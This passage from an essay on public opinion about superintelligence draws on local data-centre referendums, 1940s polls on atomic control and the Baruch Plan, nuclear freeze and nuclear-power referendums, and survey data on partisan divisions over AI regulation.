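Reasonable evidence suggests that feelings about AI contributed. CBS found that people's views of data centres were connected to their views of AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, took the complaints about bills and water seriously but argued that broader anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. In the AI Policy Institute's wording test, adding AI rules to the offer made people more willing to accept a data centre. This also suggests that feelings about AI mattered, though the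 rules included help for workers.

A link between opposing data centres and having a negative view of AI doesn't show which came first. Someone might oppose a data centre because they fear AI, or start to dislike AI after their electricity bill goes up. Some voters also held only the first opinion. If 76% opposed a local data centre and 67% expected AI to do more harm than good, at least 9% opposed the data centre without expecting AI to be harmful overall.

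The most likely explanation is that local costs gave people a reason to vote no and distrust of AI made the promised benefits less persuasive. Buchanan recalled telling participants that data centres help to run GPS and Netflix. They replied that those already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more.

### From a local site to a national choice

Suppose Ruth's town in Ohio votes on a 25-megawatt cap for data centres. She hopes superintelligence will one day cure dementia, but she votes for the cap because she worries about her electricity bill. Her brother-in-law Dale, who thinks nobody should ever build a machine cleverer than people, votes for it too. The cap passes and the company builds its data centre in another state, which satisfies Ruth but not Dale.

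Voters who reject a data centre in a local referendum can avoid its drawbacks and still get most of the benefits, because it will probably be built elsewhere. People who support a technology in general may therefore vote against it locally. Conversely, a voter in a poor town might accept a data centre for the tax revenue while hoping that Congress bans superintelligence. In a national vote on superintelligence, voters couldn't reject the technology and still expect its benefits unless they thought another country would build it, in which case the argument about competition with China would apply. National referendums on nuclear power are a closer comparison, because voters had to decide whether their country should use the technology.

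The local votes also don't show who voters think should control a superintelligence. No voter could choose a data centre run by the federal government or by a group of democracies. Some people who rejected a company's project might have accepted a public one, and others might have opposed it more strongly.

These votes make it harder to argue that Americans' caution about AI exists only in polls. Wilmington's voters rejected the rezoning for a $6 billion project, and voters in Ohio, Kansas, Maine, California and Florida approved 17 other measures banning all or some data centres. A supporter of a national superintelligence project would have to persuade such voters that its benefits were worth more to them than the investment they had just refused.

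A national project would need enormous data centres, and finding sites for them might be as hard as winning political support. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, and its next governor has promised a moratorium. Even if most Americans voted to build superintelligence, states and towns could refuse to host the data centres unless Congress overrode them.

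## Public opinion on atomic weapons, nuclear power and world government

In August 1945 Americans learned that their government had a weapon that could destroy a city, and that no other country had one. The same month, pollsters began asking who should control it. Their questions are the closest precedent for asking voters who should control a superintelligence. Since then, people in several countries have also voted on nuclear weapons, nuclear power and gene technology.

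### Keeping the atomic secret

*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) collected more than 500 American surveys on nuclear weapons, arms control and foreign policy. In four of them, Gallup asked whether the new United Nations (UN) Security Council should control the secret of making atomic bombs or the United States should keep it. In some versions, England could share the secret.

| | Aug 1945 | Oct 1945 | April 1946 | Oct 1946 |
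|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 19% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Keep the secret | 73% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| No opinion | 8% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

Most people expected the secret of the atomic bomb to get out anyway. In 1945, 65% thought the United States wouldn't be able to keep it, according to Gallup's *Timeline Polling History*. In February 1946, 85% told the National Opinion Research Center that other countries would work out how to make the bomb. Few people seem to have reasoned that the secret was worth keeping for as long as it lasted, though that would have been a reasonable view.

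Eberhart (1947) reported on a survey that combined ordinary polling with long interviews in June and August 1946, before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini. Most opponents of UN control had just said that other countries could soon build the bomb, and many did not connect the two answers. Cottrell and Eberhart published a book on the research, *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948).

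By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, but a third couldn't say what the UN was for, even in terms as general as working for peace. Among those who could, most opponents of UN control of the bomb thought it meant giving the secret away to foreign countries. They reasoned that the United States had no plans to attack anyone, so the whole world was safe as long as nobody else had the bomb. Very few considered how an American monopoly might look from abroad. An American who wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China may be reasoning the same way.

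Half the people in Eberhart's survey weren't worried about the bomb at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Few of the unworried thought the bomb was harmless. Their reasons for not worrying were that they were busy, that worrying wouldn't help, or that the government would deal with it.

### Support for international control

In March 1946, 72% of Americans said the world organisation should pass and enforce a law forbidding any country to make atomic bombs, and 75% wanted international inspectors to be able to search property in any country. A month later, 68% wanted the United States to keep the secret of how to make the bomb. If both samples represented the public and opinion didn't change between the polls, at least 40% of Americans wanted both a worldwide ban on the bomb and an American monopoly on the knowledge of how to make it.

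The two positions are compatible if keeping the secret is only a safeguard until the ban takes effect. Later polls asked what people would give up for international control. The table shows the share who would still favour it if it meant taking each listed step once the system was in place.

| What control would require | Feb 1947 | Oct 1947 | Oct 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors checking every country | 67% | 79% | 77% |
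| An end to making atomic bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| Atomic factories under an international agency | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| Giving the agency all the information it needs | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Destroying all existing bombs | 39% | 40% | 57% |

In February 1947, respondents were less willing to give an international agency the secret information it needed than to put the factories under its control. At least 11% would have handed over the factories but not the information.

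Support for destroying the bombs rose by 17 points between the last two polls. President Truman had just announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect. But the pollsters had also changed the wording to say that "all other countries" would have to do the same. Either the news or the new wording could explain the rise.

NORC's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) reports clear majorities against government ownership of leading American industries, so a general liking for public ownership can't explain the support for an international agency. People seem to have treated atomic energy as an exception because it was so dangerous, and some voters might make the same exception for superintelligence.

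### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The government did propose international control. In January 1946 it appointed a committee, which two months later produced the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The committee believed the American monopoly couldn't last, and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous activities, such as producing material for bombs, and leave the safe ones to individual countries. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that many proposals from the time began with the fact that atomic energy had both peaceful and military uses.

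Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN, and Baruch changed it. He cut back international ownership, particularly of uranium mines, and insisted that safeguards come before anything else. He also added swift punishment for violations and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. Without the veto, the Soviet Union couldn't have blocked its own punishment. It rejected the plan, and serious negotiation ended with a UN vote on 30 December 1946.

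Graham argues that public opinion influenced all of this. Most of Truman's cabinet opposed international control, but the government opened negotiations anyway, partly under British pressure and partly, he thinks, because the public clearly wanted them. His best evidence is a set of confidential polls for the State Department, one of which pollsters completed within 24 hours at the Secretary of State's request. The polls show that officials wanted to know what the public thought, but they don't show that officials would have acted differently if public opinion had been different.

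Graham's explanation of the ownership change is weaker. He says mine owners succeeded in lobbying Baruch because only a slim majority of the public favoured international ownership. But the polls showing that majority date from 1947 onwards, after Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, and their questions were about factories, not mines.

The plan's failure does not show that the public rejected international control, since only 29% of Americans had heard of the plan in July 1946. After talking with Baruch's team, Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientists building the bomb, believed that the team had no hope of agreement and was already preparing the public for a Russian refusal. When a member of the American delegation wanted to end the talks early, Baruch told him, "We must go on until the people generally come to the opinion we have."

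Opinion did move in Baruch's direction. In polls from late 1945 to the end of 1946, an average of about 37% of Americans expected the Soviet Union to cooperate. From 1947 to 1949, the average was about 22%. By October 1947, fewer than 15% thought there was a good chance of international control within a year or two, but a majority still wanted all countries to agree to it. So widespread doubt today that China would keep an AI agreement doesn't show that Americans would oppose seeking one.

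### World government, then and now

In 1946, Gallup found 54% in favour of strengthening the UN "with power to control armed forces of all nations, including the U.S.", which would have been a large step towards a world government. But Gallup also found that year that 52% opposed turning over all US armed forces and weapons, including atomic bombs, to a world parliament, even if other countries did the same.

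Both proposals would have put American forces under an international authority, but the first question was about strengthening an existing organisation and the second was about what America would hand over. The 52% opposed a step that other countries would also take, while the 68% at the end of the year opposed a unilateral American one, so the two figures don't show that opposition grew. Graham contrasts the figures but describes the 52% as opposition to a unilateral step too.

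Eberhart noticed a similar gap between what people supported in principle and what they supported in specific cases. People who knew what the UN was agreed that it should be able to settle disputes between the United States and other countries. Many even accepted a world organisation whose majority decisions would bind the United States. They still overwhelmingly refused to let it control the bomb.

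Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli tested the effect of such descriptions in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024) by varying them at random in a survey of 17 countries. Some respondents were asked about a world government with no further details. Others read that it would be democratic, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, or both. Opinion was divided on the version without details. A democratic world government limited to global issues had more support, with majorities in almost every country, though the United States was a notable exception.

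Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) ran a conjoint experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States on how to reform the UN. Respondents generally preferred designs that kept or increased the UN's authority over its members and represented citizens more directly, and they weren't simply trying to protect their own government's power.

These results are somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a joint democratic project to hold superintelligence. Ruth, the invented nurse from Ohio, would accept such a project on similar conditions. But support was higher when the authority's powers were limited, and it is hard to see how a body that held a superintelligence could convince people that its power was limited. The American exception also matters more here than for climate policy, because many of the leading AI companies are American. Respondents can also approve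 of a world government without expecting to live under one.

### The nuclear freeze votes

In 1982, Americans voted directly on nuclear weapons policy. The Reagan administration was building up US forces, and officials had talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In response, campaigners put proposals for a nuclear "freeze" on state and local ballots. California's measure told the governor to urge the federal government to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify.

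The freeze won in Wisconsin in September with about three-quarters of the vote. In November it passed in eight of the nine states that voted on it. California approved it narrowly, by 52% to 48%, and Arizona rejected it. Across the country, about 60% of those who voted on a freeze supported one.

The measures were advisory, and the government didn't follow them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe that autumn, and a year later Reagan won re-election in 49 states. Some historians think the freeze movement pushed him towards the arms control agreements of his second term, while others give more credit to the change of leadership in Moscow.

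The freeze does not fit well with Graham's main theory about how large a majority must be to affect policy. He concludes from four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980 that support below 50% rarely matters, that 60% to 69% can overcome powerful opponents inside the government, and that 70% to 79% is enough to change policy. Support for the freeze reached the 60% to 69% range, but the freeze failed. By the same theory, the 74% support for more AI regulation in Quinnipiac's poll should be enough to bring it about, but the White House has since announced only a voluntary accord.

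Graham would probably reply that campaigners also have to frame the issue well, which he considers essential when a majority is between 60 and 69 percent. Salience may matter more than framing, because a government can often wait for a majority to lose interest. Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes American concern about nuclear war as coming in cycles, with years of activism followed by years of passivity.

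### Referendums on nuclear power

European voters have had more direct influence over nuclear power. Their votes show how much depends on what exactly the ballot asks.

| Vote | What voters decided | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether to start up the finished Zwentendorf reactor | 50.5% against | Parliament banned nuclear power, and the reactor never ran |
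| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power to adopt | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Sweden doubled its reactors from six to twelve, with a target of closing them by 2010 |
| Italy, November 1987 | Whether to repeal three laws that helped the nuclear industry | 72% to 81% for repeal | Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990 |
| Italy, June 2011 | Whether to repeal a law allowing new reactors | 94% for repeal | The government abandoned its plans |

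Fewer than 30,000 votes decided the Austrian referendum. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had suggested that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against the reactor whatever they thought of nuclear power. He stayed in office after losing, and won the next election. If a president staked his reputation on a national superintelligence project, people could easily vote on it according to their opinion of him.

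Sweden held its referendum on nuclear power a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three plans on the ballot promised to end nuclear power eventually, so nobody could vote to keep it for good. The first two would let Sweden finish and use up to twelve reactors, and the third would close the existing six within ten years. One could correctly report that nearly 97% voted to end nuclear power or that 58% voted for twice as many reactors.

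The first two Swedish plans also differed over who should own the reactors. The second, which the Social Democrats and Liberals supported, called for the state or local governments to own nuclear power stations and other important new power plants. The conservative Moderate Party backed the first plan, which did not include this proposal. The second plan got twice as many votes as the first, but party loyalty could explain much of the difference. The referendum is one of the few national votes in which people could choose public control of a powerful technology separately from whether to use it.

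The phase-out promise turned out to be weak. Ten of the twelve reactors were still running in 2010, when parliament voted to let their owners replace them. A ballot that approved superintelligence "once it is proven safe" would likewise leave later politicians to decide what the condition meant.

Italy's 1987 referendum, held eighteen months after the Chernobyl disaster, asked voters three questions. Large majorities voted to remove the state's power to choose a site for a nuclear plant when local councils couldn't agree, to end payments to towns that hosted power stations, and to stop the state electricity company from joining nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions asked whether to close a reactor, but politicians took the results as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole. Campaigners in 2026 drew similarly broad conclusions from local votes on data centres.

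The 94% vote for repeal in the second Italian referendum, held three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, overstates public agreement. An Italian repeal referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate takes part, so supporters of nuclear power had good reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55%, so roughly half of all eligible voters chose repeal.

Accidents preceded three of these four votes. A serious but limited AI accident might similarly turn voters against superintelligence, in which case polls taken before the accident would be a poor guide to the result. But voters and their government can still close the other reactors after a nuclear accident, whereas they might be unable to shut down a superintelligence.

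### Asking before the technology exists

Voters in most of these cases knew what they were judging. Austrians could visit the reactor at Zwentendorf, and nearly every American knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. No superintelligence exists for voters to examine, so they have to rely on descriptions from people who disagree about it.

The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, so here too the public could give its opinion only after the important decisions had been made. In August 1945, after the war had ended, 85% of Americans approved of the bomb's use on Japanese cities, according to Graham. *If They'd Listened to the Scientists, We Might Not Need to Observe*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, describes a questionnaire sent to 250 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory a month before Hiroshima. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest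 with the fewest American losses, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender.

The scientists weren't typical citizens, so the gap between 15% and 85% doesn't measure how much the bomb's use changed people's minds. But approval of a weapon that people believe has just ended a war is weak evidence of whether they would have agreed to build it. A poll on superintelligence would have the same problem if it were taken after a superintelligence had cured a major disease.

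Americans came closer to having a choice about the hydrogen bomb before it was built. In early 1950 Gallup asked them whether the country should try again to reach an agreement with Russia before trying to make the bomb. Truman did not put the question to voters before announcing that the United States would develop it.

In an earlier vote on gene technology, on 7 June 1998, about two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Scientists already used modified animals in research, but Swiss farmers weren't growing modified crops.

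Drug companies spent heavily against the initiative, and researchers marched through Swiss cities to defend their work. They told voters that a ban would lead to job losses and delay treatments for serious diseases. The government also promised stricter rules, so people could reject the ban without leaving the industry uncontrolled. Support for a ban on more powerful AI was similarly lower when the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as an alternative.

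Parliament passed a gene technology law in 2003. Two years later, 56% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since extended several times. Together, the two votes allowed modified mice in laboratories but not modified maize in fields. Voters would find it much harder to allow some uses of superintelligence and ban others, because a system that could design a new medicine could probably also design a weapon.

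## How far AI opinion divides by party

An American ban on superintelligence, or an American project to build it, would need votes from politicians who answer mainly to their own party's supporters. Majorities of both parties' supporters think the government should regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026. They disagree more about how fast AI is moving, and the two parties' majorities take opposite sides on working with other countries.

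### The gap depends on the question

The smallest partisan gaps come from the AI Policy Institute's agree/disagree statements. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than people until they can control it. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raises both figures, which leaves less room for a gap. In another of the institute's questions, reported in Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. But mandatory safety tests before release had 72% support in each party, so more specific proposals don't always divide the parties.

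The table compares these results with polls from organisations that don't campaign on AI. These polls include an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and a March 2025 Pew survey, which Anderson and Bishop (2025) analyse in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

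| Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build it until companies can control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (Tech.co) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Put the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Keep safety rules, even if development is slower | Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Regulate AI | Reuters/Ipsos, Oct 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
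| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, Sept 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, Oct 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% | 20 |
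| Develop AI with a broad coalition of allies | Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | 58% | 30% | 28 |

None of these questions was about whether anyone should build superintelligence. In the poll closest to a vote on that, majorities of both parties supported the Sanders and Casar bill.

Republicans look much more willing to work with other countries in Gallup's poll than in Fox's. Six in ten told Fox that the United States should act independently, but only 19% told Gallup that it should develop AI alone. Gallup's options included working with a small group of close allies or with a broad coalition of "allies and friendly countries". Fox's only cooperative option was coordination with "other countries", which could include China. A Republican candidate could probably defend a joint project with Britain and Japan more easily than a treaty with every country.

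Americans divide less by party over regulating AI than over regulating business in general. In a December 2025 poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, the parties differed by 9 points over what worried them more about regulating AI. They differed by at least 34 points when the pollster asked the same kind of question about regulating business.

### What party explains

A 19-point gap, like the one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, can make party seem more decisive than it is. To see how much party explains, suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and no independents. Overall support for regulation is then 70.5%, halfway between 80% and 61%.

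Count each supporter as 1 and everyone else as 0. The variance of the individual answers, a measure of how much they differ, is 0.705 × 0.295, or about 0.208. Each party's average is 0.095 from the overall average, so the variance due to party is 0.095², or about 0.009. Party's share of the total is

0.095² ÷ (0.705 × 0.295) ≈ 0.043.

Party therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance, and the other 96% is within parties. A Republican respondent is still more likely to support regulation than oppose it.

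The gap can still matter politically. For Fox's question on coordinating with other countries, which 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans supported, the same calculation gives 0.1² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), which is also 4%. Yet a Republican senator who followed the majority of Republican voters would vote for regulation and against coordination. Even on regulation, if party leaders took up an issue only when 70% of their own voters supported it, Democrats would act and Republicans wouldn't. The calculation also gives everyone's opinion equal weight, while politicians may listen more to donors and primary voters.

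Left–right ideology explained even less in the seven-country experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on a left–right scale using their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. People on the left didn't prefer government rules to firms' rules any more strongly than people on the right did, although the researchers had predicted they would. Ideology didn't predict support for regulation either, and it mattered much less than how risky people thought AI was.

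The result is a reason not to assume that the left wants the state to control AI and the right doesn't. But it combines data from seven countries, so it could hide a division within the United States. Party also differs from ideology, since people can follow their party's politicians on an issue that has little to do with their views on income or ownership.

### Whether the gap is growing

Pollsters have asked each of the six questions below more than once, so the answers can show whether the parties are moving apart. The Pew figures come from two 2026 Pew Research Center publications, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. D stands for Democrats and R for Republicans.

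| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2022: D 31%, R 45% | 2026: D 56%, R 49% | R +14 to D +7 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | 2024: D 58%, R 70% | 2026: D 75%, R 68% | R +12 to D +7 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (Pew) | 2024: D 54%, R 70% | 2026: D 74%, R 61% | R +16 to D +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | 2024: D 59%, R 60% | 2026: D 65%, R 53% | R +1 to D +12 |
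| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Feb–March 2026: D 77%, R 53% | June–July 2026: D 80%, R 58% | D +24 to D +22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | Feb–March 2026: D 57%, R 39% | June–July 2026: D 69%, R 54% | D +18 to D +15 |

On three of the four Pew questions, Republicans used to be the more worried party and Democrats now are. The gap on concern about AI is half as wide as it was in 2022, but six points wider than in 2025, when the parties were one point apart. Only the question about companies shows a division where there had been almost none. Annenberg's party gaps narrowed slightly over four months, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Annenberg also found that opposition to data centres rose sharply in both parties at the same time.

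Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, with no significant change among moderates in either party. Fox News polls found that worry about AI rose by 10 points among Democrats and 7 points among voters overall in the two years to December 2025, which implies a smaller rise among Republicans.

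*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey that has put the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" to 11 new people a day since April 2024, reaching 8,551 people by the end of May 2026. Average support fell over that period. In this survey, the reversal between the parties dates from December 2024, the month after Trump's election victory, when support became higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to see a powerful new technology developed when their own party is in power.

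The timing fits Jones's explanation, and so do the answers to Pew's question about confidence in the government, which Pew asked under President Biden in 2024 and under Trump in 2026. But the data cover only one change of president, and Jones's respondents are paid volunteers from an opt-in panel. His explanation will look much stronger if a Democrat wins the White House in 2028 and the parties' positions reverse again.

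### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. The Los Angeles Times reports that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

Polls that press people to choose between the parties on AI show narrow leads. Democrats led by 51% to 46% in April 2026, in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll, reported in World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*. Both leads were within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the New York Times poll on which Republicans were ahead, but two weeks later AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

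Voters who called AI crucial to their choice in November leaned Democratic, which is unsurprising when Democrats were already more worried about it.

### How leaders can split an issue

Most people don't have time to study AI policy, so many look to politicians they trust. If party leaders take opposite positions and the news reports them, supporters who follow politics closely learn their side's position and start to adopt it. People who pay less attention follow later, if at all. This process, which Zaller also described, would explain why liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans have changed their views on AI while moderates haven't, though both groups may also have had other reasons to change their minds.

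Suppose Dale, the invented opponent of superintelligence, votes Republican. He hears Senator Sanders propose a ban, and then hears Trump call the warnings about AI a hoax. If Dale has never thought hard about the subject, he may assume that people he trusts have looked into it and start telling pollsters that a ban goes too far, without having learned anything new about AI.

Opinion on climate change split by party in about a decade. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that nearly half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figure was about three-quarters among Democrats and about four in ten among Republicans. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common in news coverage than clear Republican denials. They argue that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction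 to Democrats. If they are right, a Democratic campaign against superintelligence could put Republicans off the cause even if Republican leaders said little about it.

Politicians can also change their own supporters' opinions. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) chose policies, none of them about AI, on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. They told some respondents which position he supported. Republicans who were told this tended to move towards his position, including when it was the liberal one.

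Experiments that attach a party or Trump's name to an AI policy are hard to find. Verasight's poll on public ownership of AI stock comes closest, and naming Sanders lowered Republican support by 11 points. The most relevant others varied something else:

- Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, randomly varied a congressional candidate's party and position on AI. In the 17 states where Trump did best, voters of both parties reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. This measures what a policy does to a candidate's appeal, not what a party label does to the policy's.
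- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people that Democrats had used AI deceptively and others that Republicans had, then asked about an immediate halt to powerful AI. The label showed who had misused AI, not who wanted the halt.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial that was due to finish on 1 November 2026, asks some participants to think about their economic identity before they judge AI's effects. It doesn't name a party's position.

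In another part of their survey, Toscano and Stone showed people quotations about AI without the speakers' names, to avoid biasing the answers. In one, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said AI works against "the working man", and 44% agreed. Showing the names to half the sample would have tested party cues by measuring how many fewer Democrats agreed when they knew a Republican had said it.

### Two forecasts

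Some writers expect agreement between the parties to last. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports a university survey in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity. Toscano and Stone think regulation could even unify the parties. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, had already campaigned against blocking state AI laws, but their finding that voters in Trump's strongest states oppose blocking them gives Republican politicians a reason not to follow the industry. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) also finds that more Republicans favour AI regulation than oppose it, even if regulation might mean losing the lead to China.

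Others expect AI to become another partisan fight. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how they expected AI to affect jobs and prices. People who felt threatened favoured policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt. These beliefs already followed political lines, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit them.

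Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, explain how politicians can draw an issue like this into party conflict. They studied state AI laws from 2019 to 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2% of those they invited. Early laws often had support from both parties because neither party had a settled position on AI. Academics without party ties advised legislators, who could also treat AI as a matter for whichever policy area caused the least conflict. According to Jacobson and colleagues, four things can end this cooperation:

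- rival definitions of the problem
- disputes over how to solve it
- the involvement of groups that one party distrusts
- placing AI in an area that the parties already fight over

Superintelligence could trigger all four. Democrats might describe it as a threat to workers, while Republicans might describe it as a race with China. A ban would be a much stronger measure than a task force, and both Sanders and the technology companies have many opponents.

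The forecast of lasting agreement relies mostly on how many people in each party support regulation, while the forecast of polarisation relies on how opinion is changing and on the incentives politicians face. Both could be right, since majorities in both parties could go on supporting safety tests while their politicians disagree about who runs the tests and whether other countries take part. A centralised project would be more vulnerable to these disputes than a testing law, because the project's supporters would have to say who should be in charge.

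## What party conflict can and cannot reveal about a nation's choices

America's two main parties fight hard for power and distrust each other. It is tempting to conclude that the United States, given the chance, would build a dominant AI to prevail over its rivals. Written out in full, the argument has five statements:

1. Party leaders want power and distrust the other party.
2. Their voters feel the same way.
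3. So do citizens in general, including those who support neither party.
4. People who feel this way about opponents at home feel the same way about other countries.
5. The nation would therefore decide to build an AI that could dominate those countries.

Party conflict is easy to observe and polls on centralised AI are scarce, so it is attractive to use party conflict to predict whether voters would choose to build such systems. But the prediction requires four separate inferences. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The conclusion could still be true for another reason, such as fear of China.

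### Party leaders and their voters

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100. In 2016 Americans gave the other party about 30, well below their rating of atheists, according to *The Group Theory of Parties*. In 2014 nearly half of each party's supporters told Pew that the other party threatened the nation's well-being.

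Some of these people may have been rating politicians. Jon Kingzette argues in *Who Do You Loathe?* that questions about the opposing "party" vastly overstate hostility among the public, because they mix up feelings about leaders with feelings about ordinary supporters. Druckman, Klar and colleagues found in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that people asked about "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" picture committed ideologues, who are not typical of either party's voters. Low ratings of the opposing party are therefore poor evidence that the two parties' voters hate each other as much as their leaders seem to.

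Klar, Krupnikov and Ryan found that part of the apparent hostility is dislike of politics in general, and that people's dislike of their own party has grown too. The Polarization Research Lab, an academic group that studies partisan hostility, concludes in a summary that affective polarisation is largely concentrated in the strongest partisans. Many Americans support a party weakly or not at all, so findings about party voters are weaker evidence about citizens as a whole.

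People also misjudge who supports each party. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, found that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when 6% were. They thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when 2% did.

Those figures describe the parties' supporters but not their opinions. More in Common, an organisation that works against political division, surveyed 2,100 Americans about their opinions in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Its study *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) compared what people thought their opponents believed with what those opponents told the pollster. On average, Democrats and Republicans thought 55% of the other side held extreme views, when the true figure was 30%, according to The Christian Post's *Highly educated Democrats not so smart when asked about Republicans, study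 finds*. For example, Republicans thought 52% of Democrats would agree that most police are bad people, when 15% did (CNN, 2019). Democrats thought 49% of Republicans would deny that racism exists, when 21% did.

The 30% figure depends on what counts as extreme. More in Common counted a view as extreme if most people in the other party would consider it so, and says it did not try to measure extremism objectively. The gap between 52% and 15% doesn't depend on that definition, because both figures are about the same statement.

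As well as exaggerating the difference between the parties, people underestimate how varied opinions are within them. The Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity* reports that, in a survey of more than 9,400 people, both parties' supporters made this mistake even about their own party. Someone who pictures one typical Republican and one typical Democrat will probably misjudge how each party's supporters would vote on AI.

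Derek Holliday and colleagues directly compared voters with elected officials. Few voters supported breaking democratic norms. About 9% of each party's supporters favoured having fewer polling stations in areas where the other party was strong, according to Dartmouth's *Americans Support Democratic Norms, Elected Officials Don’t* (2024). Support for assaulting political opponents was 3%, but up to 59% of Americans thought the other party's members supported it.

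Some officials had acted against democratic norms even though most Americans did not support doing so. *The Majority of Americans Do Not Support Anti-Democratic Behavior*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports no significant correlation between constituents' opinions and policymakers' actions. In it, Holliday says the real gap in support for democracy is between Republican voters and Republican representatives. This is strong evidence against inferring voters' wishes from their leaders' behaviour, at least on democratic norms.

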